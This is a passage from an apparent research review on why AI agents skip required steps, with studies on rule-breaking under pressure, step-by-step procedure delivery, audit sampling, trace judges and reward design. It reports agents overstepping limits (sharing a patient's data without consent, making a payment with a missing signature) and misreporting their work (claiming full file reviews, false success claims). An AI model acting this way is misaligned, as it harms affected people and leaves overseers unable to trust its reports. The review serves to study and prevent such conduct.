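Other results count more directly against the idea that agents were saving effort. Successful runs that broke a rule took an average of 80 steps, compared with 56 for those that didn't. When the developers paired runs by the same model on the same case, the run that broke a rule was still six steps longer on average and was shorter in only a third of pairs.

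The mistakes were also consistent. In seven of the hard cases, agents got the patient everything required in 52 runs but broke a rule in every one of those runs, usually by missing the same permission. In one of these cases, a patient wants a mobility scooter and agrees that the agent may contact his doctor's office. The agent fills in the consent form and, without asking him, ticks a box confirming that he has reviewed when the consent ends and how to withdraw it. Later it books an appointment at a wheelchair clinic and gives the clinic his date of birth and insurance number, citing a consent that covers only the doctor's office.

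The case was hard, but the agent may have seen ticking the box as a formality. An agent can find a task difficult and still think one of its steps is trivial. The developers measured neither judgement, and instead sorted cases by structure, such as the number of delays and hidden contacts. Their results therefore cast doubt on the idea that the agent skipped the step because the task looked easy, but provide little evidence on whether it did so because the step looked unimportant.

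Agents did much better when they were given a list of steps known to work. The share of runs that met every requirement without breaking a rule rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 44.0% to 97.2% for Muse Spark 1.2. This suggests that agents often don't realise they need a permission, rather than deciding to go without it. A general guide to consent helped less. Agents that read it still broke a permission rule in 29% of runs, compared with 39% for agents that didn't read it.

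### Reading a rule and breaking it anyway

In Lee, Hwang and colleagues' *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), agents usually knew the rule. The benchmark has 97 scenarios set in invented organisations, and in each one the agent can't finish the job without breaking a rule. For example, an agent has to make a payment, the finance procedure requires two signatures, and the payment tool shows that one is missing. The people who could approve an exception are away, so the only acceptable course is to do the permitted part of the work, then stop and report.

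Lee and colleagues put the same rule either in the user's request or in an internal document that the agent was told to consult as part of the task. They ran each version with and without pressure to persist. In the runs with pressure, the agent's instructions included finishing the job, and if it stopped early, it received an automatic message to continue, up to six times. The table shows how often 12 open models broke the rule.

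| Where the rule was | Without pressure | With pressure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| User's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |

Moving the rule into the user's request made far more difference than removing the pressure. This comparison uses averages across models, which differed widely. Without pressure, six models broke the document's rule in at least half of the tasks, while the other six did so in about 6% or fewer.

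Other studies also found that where an instruction appears affects whether agents follow it. Shin's agents followed procedures least often (26% of the time) when the instruction was in a tool's description, and most often (65%) when Shin repeated it in several places. In a small test, Huang and colleagues gave nine older models conflicting rules in different places. The models usually followed the rules in the system prompt, project files and user's request, and usually did not follow those in skill descriptions. This may partly explain why agents sometimes skip the process in Superpowers, which comes as a set of skills.

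Half of the extra violations under pressure happened before the agent had received any reminder, so the opening instruction to finish was enough to cause them. Adding "keep going until the task is done" to an agent's prompt to stop it giving up too soon may therefore also lead to more violations.

Lee and colleagues could largely rule out ignorance of the rules as the explanation. In 98.3% of cases where an agent under pressure broke a rule from a document, the rule had appeared on its screen before it first used a work tool. In 87 of a sample of 98 such violations, the agent had written the rule in its reasoning before acting. Agents most often said they went ahead because the user wanted the job done. They often used an emergency option meant for other situations.

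The agents had run into an obstacle and could finish the job only by breaking the rule. Their behavior doesn't show that the tasks looked easy. An agent that breaks a rule in this position might still carry out a quick check that doesn't stop it from finishing the job.

### Five explanations for a missing step

An agent may skip a step because it judges the step unnecessary. This explanation matters most to the question of agents' discretion, but there is little direct evidence for it. One model's explanation for skipping Superpowers' design process was that it seemed like overkill for a to-do list, but models' explanations of their own behavior are unreliable. None of the larger studies compared agents' estimates of task difficulty with the steps they skipped.

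An agent that leaves out a step may have forgotten it, or never realised that it applied. This would explain why one correction was enough for Shin's agents and why a list of steps helped so much in *BABA-Bench*. It doesn't fit the agents in *Unfinished-Bench*, which wrote the rule down and then broke it.

An agent may also skip a step because training never rewarded it. Outsiders can't easily test this explanation, because AI companies seldom publish what their training rewards. Both this explanation and the first can be true, since a model that was never rewarded for a check in training may come to treat it as unnecessary.

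The step may have been blocked, as when nobody was available to give the second signature. Or the agent may have been unwilling to do the work properly, perhaps because it objected to its purpose. None of these studies tested for that.

The right fix depends on why an agent skipped the step. A reminder could help an agent that forgot, but the agents that had just written the rule down didn't need one. Better difficulty estimates would help only when agents skip steps because a task looks easy.

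### An experiment to separate them

To find out how much perceived ease matters, researchers would have to vary how hard a task looks separately from how hard it is. They could start with 100 small software changes like the timeout change and make four versions of each:

| | Nothing hidden | Hidden complication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Looks easy | One number in a plain settings file, and no other service depends on it | The same file, but checkout resends charges after 45 seconds |
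| Looks hard | The same edit in a file full of unfamiliar names and warnings, and no other service depends on it | The unfamiliar file, with the 45-second rule in checkout |

Every version would require the agent to read checkout's code before editing, and the complication would be visible only in that code. The two files should be the same length, because a longer file would also put more text between the instruction and the edit, making the agent more likely to forget the instruction. The researchers would then check the trace to see whether the agent opened checkout's code before editing.

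If perceived ease causes skipping, agents should skip the reading more often in both of the easy-looking versions. The hidden rule should make no difference, since an agent that hasn't opened the code can't know about it. If agents skipped less often when there was a hidden rule, they would have to be getting a clue about it elsewhere, and the researchers would need to find that clue. If the two files produced the same rate of skipping, perceived ease would probably not be an important cause for tasks like these.

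One run of each version would give 200 runs with each file. If agents skipped the reading in 20% of easy-looking runs and 10% of hard-looking ones, an experiment of this size would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Further runs could test the other explanations by changing one thing at a time:

| Explanation | Change | Expected effect if it is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forgotten | Put a lot of unrelated text between the instruction and the edit | More skipping |
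| Unrewarded | Train two copies of a small model and reward only one for reading the code | Less skipping by the rewarded copy |
| Blocked | Make checkout's code unavailable at the first attempt | More skipping |
| Unwilling | Describe the same work as serving a purpose that the model objects to | More skipping |

The researchers could also ask the agent beforehand how likely it is to get the change wrong. They should do this in only half of the runs, because the question itself might make the agent more careful. If, among runs with the same file, agents skipped the reading mostly when they had said the risk was low, this would be further evidence that they were acting on their estimates.

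## How can skipped steps be prevented, detected and audited?

A principal can make a step harder to skip without knowing why an agent would skip it, for example by changing how the agent receives the procedure.

### One step at a time

Agents usually get the whole procedure at the start. In their October 2026 study, Schabert and Peters compared this with a server that gives the agent one step at a time and releases the next only after the agent reports that it has finished. They ran 15,475 trials with four open-weight models on 13 business procedures, such as classifying dangerous goods and handling customer complaints. Each procedure had the same wording under both methods.

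In the table, a bypass is a correct answer from a run that didn't follow the procedure. The bypass figures cover only the procedure for checking business customers.

| Model | Runs that followed the procedure, whole → stepwise | Bypasses among correct answers, whole → stepwise | Change in raw accuracy (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% → 95% | 44% → 8% | +2.3 (could be chance) |
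| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% → 97% | 49% → 0% | −2.5 |
| GLM 5 | 92% → 99% | 31% → 0% | −4.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% → 99% | 48% → 0% | −3.8 |

Schabert and Peters write that the models reached the answers in the third column without using a single prescribed tool, but their measure counts any run that used fewer than half of the expected tools. Checking business customers was also the worst case. Across 12 of the procedures, bypasses made up 2.1–4.5% of all trials when models received the whole procedure at once and 0.2–0.3% when they received it one step at a time.

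With stepwise delivery, the three more capable models lost some raw accuracy, partly because they could no longer take shortcuts that had often led to the right answer. They also couldn't look ahead, which matters when a procedure has many branches. On video classification, the share of runs that followed the procedure and got the right answer fell by an average of 21.6 points. On detecting spoofed traffic, where models had often ignored the whole procedure, that share rose by 39.8 points. Stepwise delivery also cost two to three times as much per trial, since the server resent the growing conversation at every step.

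The "half the tools" threshold matters more for the shop than these averages do. An agent that did three of the engineers' four steps but never asked the payment service's owner would still pass. When Schabert and Peters required every expected tool, stepwise delivery lowered GLM's score from 87% to 84% and Kimi's from 89% to 83%. They warn that the benchmark doesn't list which tools each task really needs, so the stricter figures may be wrong too. The study is good evidence that stepwise delivery stops agents from abandoning a procedure, but not that capable agents then complete every step.

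Schabert and Peters left out a fourteenth procedure, for inspecting warehouse packages, because a bug made its barcode tool contradict the correct answer in 41% of cases. DeepSeek scored 45% when it received one step at a time and used the tool. It scored 57% when it received the whole procedure at once, because it ignored the tool and worked out the answer from the input data. The shortcut gave better answers but hid the bug, which was visible only in the stepwise records. A good agent would have reported the conflict between the tool and the input data.

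### Locks on the next action

Schabert and Peters' server accepted the agent's report that a step was finished without verifying it. A stricter server could check the log of tool calls for that step before releasing the next one. The shop's deployment tool could block any change to payment code that lacks the owner's approval, however trivial the agent thinks the change is.

*AgentLTL* (2026) tests locks of this kind using formal rules about which calls must come before others, which developers can also use as a reward in training. When a call broke a rule, blocking it and warning the agent improved compliance for five of seven models, most of all the weakest, but two strong models did slightly worse. Ending the run after a violation was the worst setting for four models because the agent had no chance to recover. A lock should therefore tell the agent what is missing and let it try again.

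Forcing an agent to run a check doesn't prevent errors that the check misses. In *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026), two Claude models approved power limits for an electricity grid and could call a safety checker first. When the checker was optional, Haiku used it in 93% of episodes and Sonnet in all of them, so making it compulsory changed little. Violations still happened, and nearly all came from limits the checker had passed using wrong records of the grid's wiring. Likewise, forcing the agent to run the payment service's tests won't prevent the double charge, because those tests pass.

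### Turning instructions into checks

Where no lock exists, the principal can look for missing steps in the trace. Most agents' instructions are ordinary prose, so somebody first has to turn them into checks. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, a tool that uses language models to do this.

AgentPex extracts only the rules stated explicitly in the agent's instructions and tool descriptions. These rules cover what the agent may write, the order of its actions, and the details it may give to a tool. AgentPex also uses the task to predict a sensible plan and the final state of the database. Language-model judges then score the trace from 0 to 100 against each group of rules. The overall score is a weighted average capped at the lowest score on the rules that AgentPex treats as critical, so a high score for politeness can't offset a missing confirmation.

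In one airline task, a customer with seven reservations asks the agent to cancel the duplicates. The agent finds two, cancels them and reports success. The benchmark gave this run full marks because the database was correct at the end. AgentPex gave it 85 and flagged, among other things, that the agent hadn't looked up the reservations again to confirm the cancellations.

AgentPex found at least one violation in 48 of the 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, got full marks from the benchmark. By far the most common violation was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which happened in 128 of the model's 140 runs and rarely harms anyone. Serious violations were much rarer. Claude did arithmetic without the required calculator 11 times and failed to check that a change had worked 30 times. OpenAI's o4-mini changed accounts seven times without verifying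 who the customer was. Some of the missing checks were steps in AgentPex's predicted plan, so the airline may never have required them.

Cao and colleagues found that newer models also often succeed while breaking a rule. *BABA-Bench*, which grades runs without a language model, found the same. In *AgentLens* (2026), which collects reviews of coding agents' runs, at least 15 of 32 reviews mentioned skipped or merged steps, work begun before approval, or failure to stop at a checkpoint.

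### How far to trust the judge

AgentPex checks a trace in about two minutes for about two cents, so a principal could afford to check every run. It is harder to establish that the tool's judges are right. Sharma and colleagues had people review 13 of its flags, and the reviewers found all 13 correct. With a sample that small, the true share of false flags could still be around 20%.

What the judge sees makes a big difference. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, took correct runs at a simulated support desk and inserted one fault into each copy, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. Many of these faults left the final reply exactly as it was. A judge that read only the customer's request and the reply still flagged 34–76% of them, depending on the type of fault, which might look like partial success. But it flagged the fault-free originals just as often, so it had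 detected nothing. (Shin's argument that text alone can't reveal a skipped step holds trivially here, since the text was identical.)

When Mohammadi showed the same model the whole trace and told it to check each step, it caught all of these faults and raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs. Its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of real runs had a fault, about 40% of its flags would be wrong. Mohammadi's faults were also simpler than many real ones, since each came from a single edit. A smaller model given the same task did far worse and flagged all 100 clean runs. An engineer who gets that many false alarms will soon stop reading them.

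Ordinary code is better than a language model at checking whether calls happened and in what order. *VIGIL* (2026) checks this with formal rules and caught 69 of 72 real violations, while a language-model judge given the same rules and traces missed 24 violations of order or timing. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that language models agreed well with people on whether an agent had read a file, but struggled to judge instruction-following across a long log. The principal should therefore use code for checks such as whether the tests ran before the deployment, and use a language model only where the answer needs interpretation.

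### Rules that an auditor can count

Some instructions are hard to check by any method. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, posted in September 2026, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027) audited an agent running on GPT-4o that guided young adults through four days of reflection on their careers. In a randomised trial, the agent's users had ended up less committed to their plans and more doubtful than people who used a written journal. The audit covered 17,930 conversation turns from two rounds of the trial, each with different instructions for the agent. Two people coded a sample of turns, and language models that had matched their judgements coded the rest.

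| Instruction | What the agent did |
| --- | --- |
| Keep replies to one or two sentences | Complied in 72% of replies |
| End each activity with the set wording | Complied in 98% of sessions |
| Ask one question at a time | Asked several in about 40% of turns |
| Get at least 15 responses per session | Managed it in 7% of sessions |
| Don't be overly agreeable | Praised or reassured the user in 52% of turns |
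| Ask gently challenging questions | Challenged the user in 1.2% of turns |

The agent followed some of the countable rules and none of the rules about manner. Most strikingly, it challenged users as rarely when told to as it did in the round whose instructions never asked for it (1.1%). The two human coders agreed less about what counted as a challenge than about anything else, but no reasonable definition would make a rate of about 1% compliant. Firmer wording may have reduced praise from the 84% seen under a milder instruction, but the participants also changed between rounds.

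GPT-4o is old, and a newer model might do better on manner, but Nepal and colleagues' advice doesn't depend on the model. They recommend writing rules that someone can check from the transcript, and then checking them. For example, they would replace "do not be overly agreeable" with a limit of one affirming phrase per reply, and none in a reply that asks for a decision. The agent may still break these rules, but someone checking the transcript will notice.

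"Review the dependent code carefully" is also a rule about manner. The shop's engineers could instead write, "Open every file that calls the payment service, and list each timeout and retry limit you find." An auditor can compare that list with the code. An agent could open the files and ignore them, but it would struggle to produce the number 45 without reading checkout's retry rule.

However, a procedure can be flawed even when the agent follows it. In the trial, the script told the agent to get decisions from users, and its habit of pressing them to decide was the only behaviour that Nepal and colleagues could link to users' later doubt.

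### A record for each permitted skip

Suppose the engineers decide that the agent may skip some steps when it thinks they are unnecessary. They then need a way to find out whether it is right. For every skip, the agent could write a short record before it makes the change:

| Entry | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Step | Reading code in other services that depends on the payment timeout |
| Reason | A search for the setting's name found it only in the payment service |
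| Estimate | 0.5% chance that the step would have revealed a problem |

The reason for skipping a step should be a fact that someone else can verify, like the broken leg in Meehl's example. *SkillCoach* (2026), a system for judging how well agents follow written skills, applies a strict version of this rule. Its judge marks a step "missing" unless it finds evidence that the agent did it. To mark the step "not needed" instead, the judge must cite a condition in the instructions that makes the step optional.

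An agent can justify a skipped step with a reason that sounds official but is false. Lee and colleagues describe an agent that had to pay out a research grant but had only one of the two required signatures. After two automatic messages telling it to continue, it paid through an exception meant for re-sending payments that a bank had returned, even though it had just written out that condition in its reasoning. It then reported that it had used this method "as per the documentation." If the agent had been required to record the date on which the bank returned the payment, it would have had to leave the entry blank or invent a date that anyone could check.

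The engineers also can't assume that the agent will record every skip. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 recent models to review sets of files and report how they had scoped the review. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread, although all the files would have fitted in its memory. The report was misleading in 80.4% of those incomplete runs, usually because the agent claimed to have read everything and otherwise because it didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file.

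By that standard, an agent would report only about one skip in five. The engineers should therefore use the trace to list the skipped steps and compare that list with the agent's records. A skipped step without a record is a breach, even if the step would have found nothing.

### Carrying out skipped steps at random

A reason for skipping a step can be true and still be a bad one. In the example record, the search did find the setting only in the payment service, because checkout's retry rule has a different name. The record doesn't show this, so somebody has to read checkout's code to discover it.

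The engineers can't do this for every skip without losing the time that skipping saves, but they can do it for a random sample, preferably before the changes go live. Suppose they carry out 300 skipped steps and find no faults. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean results in a row would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or just under 5%. So they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of the agent's skips miss a fault that the step would have caught. In general, the upper limit after n clean results is about 3 ÷ n, and a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000.

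Whether 1% is low enough depends on the stakes. By the earlier inequality, skipping pays only if the rate of missed faults times the loss per fault is less than the cost of the step. With a step that costs 5 units:

| Clean results | Upper limit on the fault rate | Cost of the sample | Skipping pays if a fault costs less than |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | about 10% | 150 | 50 |
| 300 | about 1% | 1,500 | 500 |
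| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 15,000 | 5,000 |

In every row, the sample costs three times as much as the most expensive fault it can justify risking. To justify risking a fault that costs a million units, the engineers would need 600,000 clean results, so they should keep the step.

If the sample of 300 contains one fault, the true rate could be as high as about 1.6%. If the engineers then fix the agent's instructions, they can't count the other 299 results as a clean sample, because the corrected agent needs a new one. A new version of the model also needs a new sample. If the 300 results are spread evenly over ten types of task, each type has only 30, so the fault rate for any one type could be as high as about 10% even if its 30 results contain no faults.

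When the number of skips is limited, the engineers can use an exact formula. *GateAudit* (2026) gives it for checks on a fixed set of test results. If V of N skips hide a fault and the engineers sample K of them, the chance of finding none is

C(N − V, K) ÷ C(N, K)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. In the earlier example of 1,000 tasks, the better agent skipped 740 checks, about five of which would have caught a fault. A sample of 100 would miss all five 48% of the time. To bring that below 5%, the engineers would have to carry out 333 of the 740, which is almost half the work they hoped to save. Random checks are therefore much better value for a step that agents skip tens of thousands of times than for one batch.

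Before allowing any skips, the engineers can have the agent record each step it would have skipped, along with its estimate of the chance that the step will find a fault, and then carry out the step anyway. This adds little work to the existing procedure and no risk for customers. After a few thousand tasks, the engineers would know how often the agent would have been wrong to skip a step. They could also compare its estimates with the results. If it usually estimated 0.1% and the steps found a fault 0.7% of the time, they would know to multiply its estimates by seven.

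Someone other than the agent should carry out the sampled steps, since a copy of the same model may miss the same thing in checkout's code. The method works only for steps that involve reading or testing. If the agent skipped an approval, the owner can say afterwards that they would have approved the change. This may help them decide what to approve in advance, but it doesn't give the agent the permission it lacked.

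### Who picks the sample

An agent that chose which of its skips to audit would probably offer the ones it felt sure about, even if it was honest. In the earlier comparison of two agents, only one of the 80 tasks Agent B rated highest failed. If it offered 20 of those 80, the audit would find no failures three times out of four. A random 20 of all its tasks would contain two failures on average.

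The same problem affects agents that write their own tests. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), OpenAI's Codex completed 36 programming steps. Its own tests passed and it reported success on all 36, but on 11 of them it failed most of the hidden tests.

The engineers should also draw the sample after the agent has written its record, because the agent may be more careful with a task if it knows beforehand that someone will check it. They can still use the agent's estimates, for example by checking every skip it rates as risky and a random share of the rest. They then have to calculate the fault rate for each group separately, or the risky group will make the agent look worse than it is.

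### Why failures alone mislead

Most teams investigate only when something goes wrong. This takes less work than random checks, but it misses every skipped step that hasn't caused visible trouble yet. For example, a customer who pays twice because of a skipped step may not notice for a month.

Detecting skipped steps also depends on what triggers an alarm. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The agent's automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, so a team that reviewed only failures would have read none of them. People who did read them found 23 distinct defects. The gate responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks. In a larger set of 220 conversations, a language-model judge had flagged a suspected bug in 125, often in how the agent handled the customer's confirmation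 of an order, but nobody had connected the judge's notes to the gate.

Looking only at failures can also make skipping seem more dangerous than it is. Suppose the shop has ten incidents in a year, and the agent skipped the tests before eight of them. If it skipped the tests on 900 of 1,000 changes, 0.9% of the untested changes caused an incident, compared with 2% of the tested ones. This doesn't show that skipping is safe, since the agent probably tested the riskier changes. A random sample of skips avoids both problems because it includes skips that turned out well and shows what the missing step would have found.

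### Comply or explain

Company law has used a similar arrangement since 1992, when a British committee chaired by Adrian Cadbury published a code of good practice for company boards. Companies listed in London didn't have to follow the code, but they had to say whether they did and explain any departure. Under the present UK code, for example, the chief executive shouldn't go on to chair the same company's board. A company may still make that appointment if it explains why, and shareholders who dislike the explanation can vote against the directors or sell their shares.

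The explanations are often poor. Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud (2010) studied 245 British companies from 1998 to 2004 and found that compliance rose, but that companies that departed from the code frequently gave standard, uninformative reasons. The European Commission reported in 2011 that companies in EU member states had failed to adequately explain more than 60% of their departures, and that some gave no reason at all.

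Some evidence also favours letting companies depart from the code. In a 2007 paper, Arcot and Bruno found that companies that departed for genuine reasons specific to their circumstances performed better than all the others, including those that complied fully. This may be because well-run companies write better explanations, rather than because the code held the others back. Still, the result suggests that a specific reason is worth more than a general one, and that a principal shouldn't treat every departure as a fault.

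An AI agent can write a detailed, plausible explanation for each skipped step in seconds, so its explanations will probably look better than a company secretary's. The quality of the writing is therefore nearly useless as evidence that an explanation is right. The shop's engineers can check the explanation by reading checkout's code, which gives them an advantage over shareholders, who can't rerun a year with a different chair to see whether the company's explanation was right.

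## Can an agent be trained to use discretion well?

A principal can use locks and audits with any agent. The company that makes the model can also try to change how the agent behaves, mostly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts each task several times, and a grader, usually a program or another model, gives each attempt a score called the reward. Training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The reward often covers the whole attempt, so training can strengthen every action in a successful attempt, including those that contributed nothing.

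### How a reward can teach skipping

Suppose a developer wants an agent that is both right and quick. The agent gets 1 for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one, minus a charge for effort. A certain check raises the success rate from 97% to 98% and costs 0.02. The average rewards are:

Skipping: 0.97

Checking: 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96

Training will favour skipping the check because the reward treats a double charge to hundreds of customers the same as a misspelled word. If each failure actually does 50 units of harm, skipping is worth 0.97 − (0.03 × 50) = −0.53 on average, and checking is worth 0.96 − (0.02 × 50) = −0.04.

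Scoring a failure at −50 instead of 0 may not help if the developer uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method. GRPO compares attempts at the same task, and its standard version divides the differences in score by the spread of that task's scores. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, 97 succeed with or without the check, two fail either way, and one succeeds only with it. If half the attempts at each task skip the check, skipping scores 0.02 higher on 99 tasks, and checking scores about 51 higher on the other. After the division, these differences are all the same size, so 99 tasks train the model to skip the check and one trains it to check, however large the penalty is. Some versions of GRPO leave out the division or compare scores across tasks, and a developer who wants rare faults to matter should probably use one of those.

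The spread of scores also matters in practice. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicts the growth of a behaviour during reinforcement learning from how common it is beforehand and how far its rewards exceed those of the alternatives, measured in units of that spread. Across 318 training runs, the reward gains predicted by a related equation had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains.

Skipping checks can also become hard to reverse. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that raising the probability of successful attempts makes a model explore less, so it finds fewer new ways to succeed. An agent that nearly always skips a check will seldom run it on a task where it would help. In a small simulation in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), traits that accompanied high reward became more common even though they weren't part of the reward, but a trait that no action displayed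 could not spread. A model that never runs a check therefore needs to see examples of it before reward can reinforce it.

The simplest fix is to stop deducting reward for mandated steps, so that checking scores 0.98 and skipping scores 0.97. But this helps only with steps that improve the result. The owner's approval and the log entry don't make a timeout change more correct, so a developer who wants the agent to learn to take those steps has to reward them directly.

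### Rewarding the procedure

The language behind *AgentLTL*'s locks can also supply such a reward. It uses temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens before and after what. One of its formulas is:

G(search → F cite)

G means "at every point in the run", the arrow means "if … then", and F means "now or at some later point". The whole formula means "Whenever the agent searches, it must eventually cite."

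A program tests the formula by checking that each search in the trace has a citation somewhere after it. The sequence search, search, cite passes because one citation can follow both searches, while search, cite, search fails because no citation follows the last search. A run with no searches also passes, so a developer who wants the agent to search needs another formula that requires it.

Small choices in these formulas matter. For the timeout change, the shop could use AgentLTL's "before" rule to require that the agent read checkout's code before editing. But that rule counts as broken if either action is missing. An agent that read the code, found the 45-second rule and sensibly stopped would fail. A better formula uses W, or "weak until":

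(not edit) W read_checkout

This means that the agent makes no edit until it has read checkout's code, and a run with no edit passes.

Each formula has a weight, and the compliance score is the share of the total weight that the run satisfies. In training, this score made up half of the reward, with a quarter for the answer and a quarter for how closely the calls matched a model run. If the shop gave its four steps equal weight, an agent that made the right change without approval would score 0.75 for compliance and about 0.72 overall, compared with 1 for a complete run. Partial credit rewards a weak agent for partial progress, but it also means that skipping approval lowers the score moderately instead of disqualifying the run.

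Elkoussy and Perez, who developed AgentLTL, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on 300 tasks with 16 attempts at each. The tools did simple arithmetic and had names like "tool_a", so the model couldn't guess the procedure from them. The tasks followed 15 templates, such as a loop or a choice between two branches.

| Test | Correct answers, before → after | Compliance score, before → after |
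| --- | --- | --- |
| Training templates with new numbers | 4.8% → 67.5% | 0.56 → 0.85 |
| Two unseen templates | 7.7% → 46.2% | 0.63 → 0.80 |
| Unseen tool names | 23.1% → 61.5% | 0.65 → 0.77 |
| Full benchmark of longer tasks | 13.4% → 57.2% | 0.56 → 0.78 |
| Benchmark tasks with no counterpart in training | 13.3% → 46.7% | 0.61 → 0.72 |

The gains on unseen templates are good evidence that the model did more than memorise call sequences, though that test had only 39 tasks. Part of the gain on the full benchmark came from the model no longer repeating calls pointlessly, since the average run fell from 50.5 calls to 9.1. The model still solved none of the tasks that combined nested loops with branches.

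This result is much better than that of Shin's pilot, in which small models trained on examples never completed the whole procedure. But the experiment trained compliance rather than discretion, because every task had one right procedure and skipping a step was never the right choice. The reward also discouraged extra care. A quarter of it was based on the model run, and one additional call cut that quarter by almost two thirds. An agent trained this way might learn not to open a file unless told to.

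The arithmetic tasks also required agents to follow the procedure to get the answer, while capable agents can often get an answer without it. In a separate test, Elkoussy and Perez asked three models they had not trained where functions and classes were defined in public software projects. Qwen3.5-397B was right about half the time, but none of its correct answers was fully supported by what its tools had returned. Across the models, accuracy fell from 52% on popular projects to 24% on obscure ones, which suggests that the models were relying on memory. Elkoussy and Perez say it is unclear whether their reward would work on larger models, where such shortcuts are harder to train away.

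### Thinking less about easy problems

Researchers have had more success training models to vary how long they think. *When2Think* (Shim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained a small reasoning model on competition mathematics. Before training, the researchers had a reference model attempt each problem several times and recorded its success rate and average answer length.

The new model then received a bonus only for correct answers. A correct answer without extended reasoning got the full bonus. With reasoning, the bonus shrank as the answer got longer, and it shrank faster on problems that the reference model usually solved. For an answer of average length, the model kept about 41% of the bonus if the reference model always solved the problem, and about 91% if the reference model solved it a tenth of the time.

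A model can learn to match its effort to a problem's difficulty without anyone telling it how hard the problem is. On a set of 500 problems, a trained model used extended reasoning on about 20% of the easiest problems and over 70% of the hardest. On problems from a harder competition, it used extended reasoning every time but wrote 28% less text than before training, and the share it solved within three attempts rose from 46% to 56%. On altered versions of school problems, its answers became 78% longer and its success rate rose by about six percentage points.

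This doesn't show that an agent could learn to vary mandated checks in the same way. A mathematics problem contains everything the model needs, and more thought can reveal that it is hard, but more thought about the timeout change won't reveal a rule in a file the agent hasn't opened. Also, when the mathematics model thought too little during training, its answer was wrong and received no reward. If an agent skips the owner's approval, the result usually looks the same as if it had asked. On the easiest problems, Shim and colleagues' model was right 95.8% of the time, which is acceptable for mathematics practice but far too low for payments.

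Another approach estimates difficulty from the model's internal activity while it works. *DyCon* (Tu, Li et al., 2026) fitted a simple predictor on 600 problems and used it to discourage the model from second-guessing itself when little difficulty seemed to remain. One 7-billion-parameter model then wrote 16–39% less text on six mathematics tests without losing accuracy. But *DyCon* measured difficulty by how much reasoning the model still had to do before answering. An agent about to change 30 to 60 has little reasoning left, so this measure would rate its task as easy regardless of what checkout's code contains.

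### Rewards for calibrated confidence

A developer can also reward the agent for estimating its chance of success accurately. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, asked models to state a confidence q, between 0 and 1, with each answer. The reward was

correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer given with 99% confidence scores about −0.98, and one given with 60% confidence scores −0.36.

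If the true chance of success is p, the average reward works out as

p² − (q − p)²

The model does best when its stated confidence equals its probability of being right, and it still gains from being right more often. Damani and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, while their method improved it substantially and kept accuracy high, including on kinds of questions that weren't in the training.

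*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why the penalty's upper limit matters. A logarithmic penalty has no limit, so a model could score better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with almost no confidence than by making an honest attempt. For example, if the model had an even chance of answering correctly, an honest attempt would earn −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer would earn about 0.

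The squared penalty is weakest where the agent most needs accurate estimates. Suppose a check carries a loss of 0.02 and always catches a fault that would cause a loss of 50. The agent should skip the check only if the chance of a fault is below 0.02 ÷ 50, or 0.04%. If the agent says 0.04% and the true chance is 3%, it should have checked, but the squared penalty for its mistaken estimate lowers its average reward by only about 0.0009. A logarithmic penalty would lower it by more than a hundred times as much. A logarithmic penalty gives the agent an incentive to fail on purpose only when its chance of success is below about 65%, so it may suit tasks that look easy, though a developer would have to test this.

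Adam Kalai and colleagues made a related proposal in a 2025 paper on why language models make things up. They suggested stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each test question, so that a model knows how sure it should be before answering. The shop could likewise tell its agent how much a double charge costs.

### Rules or reasons

The shop could train an agent on the rule "Read every file that calls the payment service." It could also train the agent on the reason for the rule, which is that other services may depend on how long a payment takes. An agent that understood the reason might check a message queue that the rule didn't mention. But it might also decide the reason doesn't apply today and skip the reading.

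Experiments suggest that models trained on reasons and general principles can apply them to new situations. Sandipan Kundu and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) trained models using feedback based on a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". The largest models learned to avoid several kinds of bad behaviour that the principle didn't name, such as expressing a desire for power, though more detailed principles gave finer control over particular harms. Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) taught models the text of safety policies and trained them to reason about those policies before answering. The models got better at refusing harmful requests and at accepting harmless ones, and the training carried over to languages and encodings it hadn't covered.

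The reason behind an action can also change what a model learns from it. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, and it began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. This didn't happen when the user in the training examples requested the same code for a computer security class. So if training examples show an agent skipping checks without a good reason, the agent might learn that carelessness is acceptable in general.

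More recently, OpenAI used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to train broad traits such as truthfulness, and reported improvements on several other tests of alignment. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, but got much weaker results on others. They suspect their training data wasn't good enough and that newer models had less room to improve.

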